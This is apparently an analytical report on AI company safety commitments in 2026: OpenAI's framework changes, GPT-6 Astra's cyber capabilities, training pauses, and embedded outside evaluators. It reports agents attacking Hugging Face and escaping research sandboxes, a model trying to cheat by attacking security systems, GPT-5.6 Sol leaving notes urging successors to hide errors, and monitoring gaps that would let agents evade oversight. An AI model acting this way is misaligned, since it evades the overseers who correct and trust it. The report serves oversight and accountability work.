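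This is a narrower retreat than Anthropic's. OpenAI must still keep strong safeguards until a rival has released a system, and it must announce any exception. But OpenAI then only has to do better than the least careful developer. The condition on overall risk is also weaker than it looks, because once a rival has made dangerous help widely available, OpenAI could lower its safeguards a long way and still argue that it had added little risk.

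OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are good enough for an ordinary release, it considers four things, including the risk that other companies' models already pose. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce how much that risk influenced a decision. Outsiders would therefore learn about a formal exception but might never learn that a rival's conduct had changed the outcome of an ordinary decision. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its published explanations of its most difficult decision so far, on GPT-6 Astra.

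In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. It wrote that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that it would address the problem by banning political campaigning and investigating misuse. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research topics, partly because much of the relevant information is classified. These changes have plausible reasons unrelated to competition, but they left OpenAI with fewer risks that could formally delay a release.

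### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to halt further development once a model reached that level, until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before that happened.

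In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, its next flagship model. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by human experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

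OpenAI chose the stricter classification, although a company eager to release quickly could have argued that these results fell short of "many" critical systems. As a result, it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

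OpenAI then decided that these safeguards were sufficient. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, the models were given very hard tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The company began rolling Astra out on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

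These are large improvements, but OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would have been too low. Its post says the safeguards must cover both malicious users and a model acting without authorisation, but gives no pass mark for either. It also links to the 2025 framework, not an updated one. Two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had written that it "will evolve" the framework. The company therefore seems to have set out its Critical standard in blog posts at about the time it judged that Astra met it.

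Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development depends on how strictly the promise is read. The company paused some of Astra's training, then continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. On 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, four days before it announced that Astra was at the Critical level. If the security rules it had adopted by then count as the promised standard, the restart complied. An outsider would need internal records to know when OpenAI settled on that standard and whether anyone checked the restart against it.

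### Two training pauses and a withheld model

OpenAI first paused training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer.

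The main text of OpenAI's framework did not plainly require a pause of this kind. If there is evidence that safeguards aren't working as expected, OpenAI promises only to check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI separately made a more general promise to respond to unacceptable safety risks, including by slowing or stopping work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, and it described the summer pause as an example.

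The pause was limited. OpenAI said it was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". Still, some of the new precautions are demanding. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the models being monitored. Staff are expected to pause an activity if the monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving an amount.

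A second pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and sent teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped their enclosures, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, moved its research models into offline environments and resumed training on 1 October.

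OpenAI said the exercise had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That does not rule out a route that would take more effort. Outsiders learned about the restart only when the company described it on 23 October, about three weeks later. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems after a separate review. OpenAI told them it had repaired the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

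Three days before training resumed, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework for them. The post therefore described good practice but gave outsiders no rule against which to check the restart.

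OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for staying within its scope, so a good result for one model evidently did not carry over to the next.

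On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company had held back because it needed more time. Holding back a nearly finished product tests a commitment more than pausing an experiment does, because the company has already paid for most of the work and customers may turn to a rival. But outsiders can verify only that the model did not come out when planned. Without the test results, they can't tell how far it fell short, or whether commercial or technical problems also contributed to the delay.

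### Why the cases are hard to generalise

Written promises did not predict these companies' behaviour very well. OpenAI's framework included an exception for careless rivals, yet in the summer of 2026 the company held back training that the framework did not clearly require it to stop. Anthropic's looser policy does not prove that the company has become less careful, because it can still choose to delay where it no longer promises to. However, anyone who has to plan around a company's conduct can rely much less on its freedom to delay than on a duty to do so.

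The two training pauses also followed incidents that embarrassed OpenAI. Hugging Face was the victim of the first, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret. The decisions on Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra are better evidence that a framework or an internal test can restrain a company, since OpenAI based both on its own findings about a model that had not yet caused any known harm. But they came within about ten weeks of the Hugging Face attack, while customers, reporters and politicians were watching OpenAI closely. Wildeford's warning that public pressure works only while people pay attention applies here too.

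OpenAI also had selfish reasons to pause. An agent that escapes can damage the company's own systems, expose it to lawsuits and frighten its customers. The pauses would reduce the danger whatever the motive, but this self-interest suggests that companies will restrain themselves more readily over dangers that would quickly harm them than over, say, a small increase in the chance that a stranger builds a biological weapon two years later.

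Nobody outside these companies knows how often a worrying result led to no delay. The dismissed warnings at OpenAI that Basu recounts may be one example. Announcing a pause makes a company look responsible, but a company has little reason to announce that it considered a pause and carried on, so the known pauses can't show how often companies keep their commitments. A more convincing case of a kept commitment would be a company that withheld a model because of a private test result, at a time of little public attention, while a rival released something similar and took its customers.

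### Whether companies could slow down together

If one company's pause achieves little because its rivals continue, the obvious remedy is for them to pause together. Amodei proposed in September 2026 that companies coordinate on the pace of development. OpenAI had already moved partly in that direction. In July it treated pacing as a future need, and in August it used the word "pacing" for its own slowdown, though it did not ask its rivals to slow down too.

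Competition law makes a joint slowdown risky. US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly looks much like one. That is why Amodei wants a waiver, and the lawsuit over an alleged slowdown gives companies a practical reason to wait for the waiver. A company that decides independently to slow down, as OpenAI says it did, is much safer because it has made no agreement with its competitors.

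Conditional promises fall between the two. Anthropic has promised to match its competitors if all of them can show strong safety measures, a promise that needs no negotiation. If every leading company published the same promise, each would have a reason to be careful as long as the others were. A court might still treat matching public promises as evidence of an agreement, particularly if the companies had discussed them beforehand.

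Such promises also have a practical weakness, because no company has to act first. Anthropic's applies only if there is strong evidence about every competitor with a highly capable model, so one careless or secretive competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. An antitrust waiver would let the companies talk, but to get that evidence they would still need a way to inspect one another's training or have someone they all trusted do it.

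The White House Accord leaves this gap open, because its controls and deadlines do not limit how fast signatories may develop new models. Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. It adds that countries that do this should try to harmonise their standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom. Companies that slowed down to comply with a regulator would not be making a deal with their competitors, which would remove most of the antitrust problem.

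## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Many of the records needed to judge Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions, such as training logs, internal messages and monitoring alerts, never leave the companies. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator that works inside a company with access to some of its internal systems, records or staff. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made seven arrangements for embedded evaluators, or early versions of such arrangements, on very different terms.

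### What a test before release misses

Since GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, these tests covered working alone on long tasks, deceiving overseers, planning laboratory work and hacking. They helped establish what the model could do, but a model can cause harm before it is ready for release.

During training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator who receives only the finished model will not see such notes unless the company shares them, and cannot check how the company responded.

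Testing a model also reveals little about whether the company's own procedures work. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to get around security restrictions and act with its user's full permissions. These weaknesses were in OpenAI's infrastructure, so even a thorough test of the model alone would probably have missed them.

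Models can also recognise a test, as Bengio and colleagues warned. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers that it thought it was being tested. LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»* reports that Anthropic found signs in about 13% of automated scenarios that the model had noticed something unnatural about the conversation. A model that recognises a test tends to follow its rules more strictly. This is less of a problem with logs of ordinary internal use, though a model might suspect a test there too.

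Time and confidentiality limit these tests further. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR had relatively little time with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models in 2025. METR wrote at the time that "pre-deployment capability testing is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final model, a version without guardrails and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post before publication.

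### The pledges and the minimum conditions

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators as the first step in his plan for pacing AI development. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Chief executive Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Within days, OpenAI added that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

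OpenAI then published four areas for outsiders to assess and seven principles for their work. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before evaluators publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such delays are common practice for security flaws, since publishing an unrepaired flaw can help attackers, but it is harder to justify delaying a finding that a company's safety procedures are poor.

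More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed a more demanding list, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September. It sets five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and do not make payment depend on what they find.
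- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them say publicly where they disagree with one another or with the company.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms, and can speak freely to the company's board. The company can request redactions only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
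- Evaluators have protection against retaliation for unwelcome findings, including lawsuits and loss of funding.
- Evaluators have the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, including private conversations with employees. Exceptions cover only sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which evaluate AI companies' models. Evaluators stand to benefit from generous access and secure funding, but they also know from experience which restrictions hinder their work.

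Two people familiar with the negotiations over the right to publish told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control, because they feared that evaluators' reports would reveal trade secrets. By 8 October, Anthropic had become more open with some evaluators. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

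### How an embedded assessment works

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, is sending a team of six to work inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, which Apollo calls subversion. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess. For each claim, the table lists the records an evaluator would need and a result that would count against it. The last column is inferred from the wording of the claims.

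| Claim | Records needed | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivize subversion | Training tasks, the model's reasoning and the rewards it received | The model earned higher rewards for hiding errors or evading checks |
| Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion | Test results, and access to the models to run new tests | The model subverts its instructions in a fair test |
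| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Logs of internal use and behaviour flagged by monitors | One confirmed attempt |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Monitoring systems and the model's raw reasoning | The model subverts its instructions and the monitors find no sign of it |

To assess the claim about training, Apollo first has to settle which models and period the claim covers. It can then search the training records for tasks in which a model hid a mistake, and compare the reward for hiding it with the reward for admitting one. OpenAI is providing code, datasets, training results with rewards and available reasoning, and access to checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Apollo can compare earlier and later checkpoints to see whether concealment became more common. It can also look at records of OpenAI's interventions in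 training, which may show whether the company noticed the problem and corrected it.

A single training task that rewarded concealment would make the claim literally false, but it might not have had a lasting effect on the model. A useful report would therefore cover how often training rewarded concealment and whether the model went on to conceal things elsewhere. The notes that GPT-5.6 Sol left for its successors show that this question matters in practice.

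The four claims also depend on one another. A clean log of internal use is reassuring only if the monitors would have caught an attempt at subversion. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model made three attempts and the monitors had an independent 50% chance of catching each. The chance of missing all three would be 0.5³, or 12.5%. If the chance of catching each were only 10%, the chance of missing all three would be 0.9³, or about 73%. Evidence on detectability therefore determines how much weight to give the logs, and how much to give tests in which evaluators look for hidden intentions in a model's reasoning.

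Apollo plans to publish two reports, one on incentives in training and one on the other three claims. Each will give Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

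A stricter rule applies to conversations with employees. Apollo can't publish what it learns from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from errors and rumours, but it could also keep an employee's account of an ignored warning out of a report if no other record of the warning exists.

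### Seven arrangements in autumn 2026

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the company's arrangement with METR on 15 October and its work with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consultancy Accenture. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments with Apollo, METR, Transluce (a non-profit that studies model behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' internal workings). In the table, a dash marks a term that remains unclear.

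| Arrangement | Scope | Staff and duration | Access to systems and employees | Funding | Right to publish | Right to redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people, from October 2026 | Internal tools roughly on a par with Anthropic's risk teams; employees may share information as with a colleague; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | METR takes no payment | Yes, and Anthropic has no veto | Narrow categories set in advance; METR may dispute redactions in public |
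| Anthropic and Accenture (Faculty) | Model evaluations, adversarial testing and alignment | — | Not settled when announced | — | Anthropic reserves approval for new evaluators | Covered by approval |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | — | Narrow investigation | — | Needs Anthropic's approval | Covered by approval |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Four claims about subversion | Six people, four months | Agreed models, training records and monitoring data; employees selected by OpenAI | — | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
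| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a later test of monitoring | — | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | METR takes no payment | Yes, after redaction | Confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected evaluations and safety documents | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | Yes, except results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
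| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | — | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | — | Will publish findings as work progresses | Confidential information |

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The middle tier gets more information and may publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier, which adds employee-like access. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after its current review.

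The evaluators at OpenAI will also do different kinds of work. METR will set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected, looking for failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. Transluce will judge how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make improvements. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI companies closely, thinks this looks much like contract work. It may make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders less of an independent check.

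### How the terms compare with the promises

METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to meeting the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions. METR's six staff have company computers, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic can't stop them from publishing. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. If METR objected to a redaction, readers would at least learn that the two disagreed.

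Evaluators' access still falls short of the Forum's standard. Anthropic withholds model architecture, the design of the network, although the Forum would exempt only the data of customers and other third parties. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. The company says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when a risk assessment really needs them. That may be a reasonable compromise, but Anthropic decides whether an assessment needs them.

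Anthropic's other two arrangements fall further short of the conditions. SecureBio can't publish without approval, so it lacks full editorial control. Accenture is harder to judge. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, will carry out the evaluation, but Accenture also does other business with Anthropic. If that other business is significant, the arrangement breaks the Forum's rule on independence even if Faculty's staff are scrupulous, because Accenture could lose the business over a harsh report. Anthropic itself says evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally.

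The clearest evidence about Altman's pledge comes from Transluce, one of OpenAI's own evaluators. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Transluce will see selected material for six weeks and can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers should be able to see whether the limits mattered.

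The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably a more serious restriction. Embedded evaluation is valuable largely because it can reveal dangers before release, but Transluce can report publicly only on models that OpenAI has already released. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes there directly. The assessment will have done some good if the committee acts on a warning about an unreleased model, but Transluce can't use its report to tell the public if the committee does nothing.

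Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised OpenAI for approving evaluators' staff and choosing whom they may interview. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, so it is not a neutral observer. The article also pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had written that evaluators of unreleased models would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, including training code.

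Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, made a similar criticism in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack. She considers interviews important because employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which makes it hard for an employee to report a manager privately through Apollo.

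OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the evaluators would have "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" that its researchers use. The records promised to Apollo and METR go well beyond what METR received for its test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

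The reply about standards is only partly convincing. No public body has set a standard, and nobody has tried embedding for long enough to know which terms work best. But the Forum had published its conditions two months earlier. It also maintains AEF-1, a standard for the terms on which evaluators operate, and Transluce will use it to document its work at OpenAI. The promise of deeper access will be easier to check, because Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, although they have not settled the details.

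OpenAI says the assessments also support its commitment to outside auditing under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that they satisfy the Accord. He welcomes the work and considers all four organisations good choices, but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge. That conclusion is hard to dispute on the terms published in November.

### How far secrecy justifies the limits

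Companies have a legitimate reason to restrict evaluators' access. An evaluator who has seen how one developer trains its models could help a rival, deliberately or by accident, and METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Hackers may also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems. By METR's account, neither incident involved a developer's secrets, but both give developers reason to worry.

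Some precautions protect secrets without giving a company much control over the findings. In the summer pilot, METR's and Redwood's researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. At Anthropic, METR's embedded team works separately from the rest of METR, so even METR staff on other Anthropic projects can't see its work. Companies also discussed barring a person embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

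Pre-approved interviews are harder to defend on the same grounds. They may keep evaluators away from secrets unrelated to their task, but they also influence which problems evaluators hear about. Broad redactions pose a similar problem, because the information that makes a model commercially valuable can also explain its risk. In the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, although they said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

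### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to speak to them. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) quotes the company's statement that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In his account, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the company told him it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor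 its agents' reasoning.

Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. The researchers wrote in their open letter that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Balesni's work involved other companies because he was seeking commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reports that the three also denied being the source of a press article about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model.

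OpenAI gave a different account on 9 October, saying that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". In the full statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company insisted that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It said it would not debate individual employment matters in public, and that it was still completing contracts with outside assessors.

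Outsiders can't settle the dispute on this evidence. OpenAI has not publicly described the additional breach, which might reflect ordinary discretion about former employees or a weak case. Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most commentators outside the company believed the researchers, but few of those commentators could have seen the evidence. Both accounts could also be partly true if the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in less critical employees.

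Whichever account is right, other staff now know that OpenAI dismissed three colleagues in a dispute involving contact with outside safety organisations, and they may tell evaluators less as a result. Clear written rules on what staff may share would make them less afraid to talk. The Forum asks for candid, private conversations with staff, but the protection against retaliation it asks for covers only the evaluators. Staff may therefore be unwilling to talk even to an evaluator who has every protection on the Forum's list.

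Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. In November OpenAI went ahead with METR, but on a narrower scope than METR wanted. There is no public evidence that the dismissals were the cause. Korbak said afterwards that Altman's promise of employee-like access had been "just an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

### A very small profession

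METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's team at OpenAI have twelve people in total. Transluce, METR's other teams and the remaining evaluators will add to that, but the number is tiny compared with the staff of the companies they examine. Wang roughly estimated that the 1,386 employees who had signed Pacing the Frontier by early October made up about 8–10% of all staff at frontier laboratories, which would put the total between 14,000 and 17,000 people.

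A handful of organisations carry out much of this evaluation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists twelve evaluations that METR carried out in partnership with developers between March 2023 and September 2026, all of models from OpenAI or Anthropic. METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the developers' involvement. A mistake in METR's methods could affect assessments of both leading American companies, which is one good reason to embed several evaluators.

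METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, an evaluator's fear of losing a fee. Developers do give it access to models and tokens (units of model use), which it also uses for research and engineering. But METR can't do its embedded work if a company withdraws access, and the company decides whom to invite. In the Gujarat trial, by contrast, plants under the new rules neither chose nor paid their auditors. Donors can also have views about AI, so relying on donations does not make an evaluator neutral on every question.

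Goodfire's position is different because it is a business. OpenAI considered buying it for more than five billion dollars, The Information reported, and Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests some attachment to independence. Still, Goodfire might one day sell itself to OpenAI or compete for its contracts, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with the company.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a public authority, while METR is inside Anthropic by invitation. A regulator that licensed auditors would change who decides which outsiders may enter.

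### What METR's reviews have found

METR reviewed companies' own risk assessments before it had embedded teams. In 2025, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, that is, of acting on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared its draft report both with and without redactions, so METR could see the material withheld from the public.

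METR's reviewers warned that the techniques in Anthropic's report would become insufficient as models learned to subvert tests and safeguards. They also had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith for many claims, and they acknowledged that their methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review. An evaluator with direct access to training logs could check some of those answers.

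METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assessed whole companies instead of individual models. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, along with non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and how fast development was moving. METR also drew on its own tests and on a recent embedded exercise in which it tried to defeat a company's safeguards.

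METR wrote a private report for each participant and then published a joint report, which could include only the non-public information that participants had approved. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, independent of product launches, so it can cover dangers from models that a company uses only internally. But the approval process gave participants considerable influence over the evidence readers saw.

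METR published its clearest finding about the inside of a company in November 2026, after spending about eleven weeks analysing data from Anthropic and interviewing employees to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The models' scores on standard tests had risen as much in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. METR attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI.

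The finding was awkward for Anthropic because the company was preparing to go public and its chief executive had just urged the industry to slow down. The finding's publication is some evidence that invited evaluators can report unwelcome facts. Anthropic had started the project before its September pledge and treated it as separate from METR's embedded team, so the project is not yet a test of that arrangement.

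Anthropic also redacted a lot. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that explaining exactly what drove the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. The argument is plausible, and the secrecy also suits Anthropic's business. METR's team was uncertain and had some disagreements about the size of the acceleration, and the redactions kept it from publishing its more detailed estimates.

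## Government testing institutes that cannot compel access

A government testing institute has some advantages over private evaluators such as METR and Apollo. Taxpayers fund it, so it doesn't need contracts from the companies it tests, and its staff can consult intelligence officers and weapons specialists with classified knowledge. In Britain and the United States, however, such an institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

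### The two institutes and their authority

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The British government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Like any part of a department, it can hire researchers, run experiments and sign agreements. But no Act of Parliament entitles it to examine a company's model, whereas the European Commission can demand information from developers under the EU AI Act.

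The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It began in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In May 2026 it still had no permanent legal standing. Some lawmakers had drafted bills to grant it, but Congress had not passed any. CAISI's role therefore rests largely on instructions from the commerce secretary, who has made it the industry's main government contact for testing.

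CAISI gets its access through agreements with individual companies. OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs in 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced. These five don't include Meta, which signed the White House Accord in September, although Tom's Hardware counted them as every major frontier developer in the country.

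### How a test by agreement runs

Developers give evaluators access to a model, usually before its public release. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none. A model that refuses dangerous questions may still be able to answer them if attackers bypass the refusals or steal the model weights. Testing without safeguards lets evaluators measure what the model could do in those cases.

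Evaluators from other parts of government may then take part, giving feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. This matters most for weapons, because a good test question about a biological weapon may contain information that the government would not want to give a company or publish.

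This expertise is harder to use than to promise. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers, but lacks usable arrangements for clearing staff and sharing data between agencies. It also needs the developers' models, methods and talent, and an agreement with a developer provides only access to the model.

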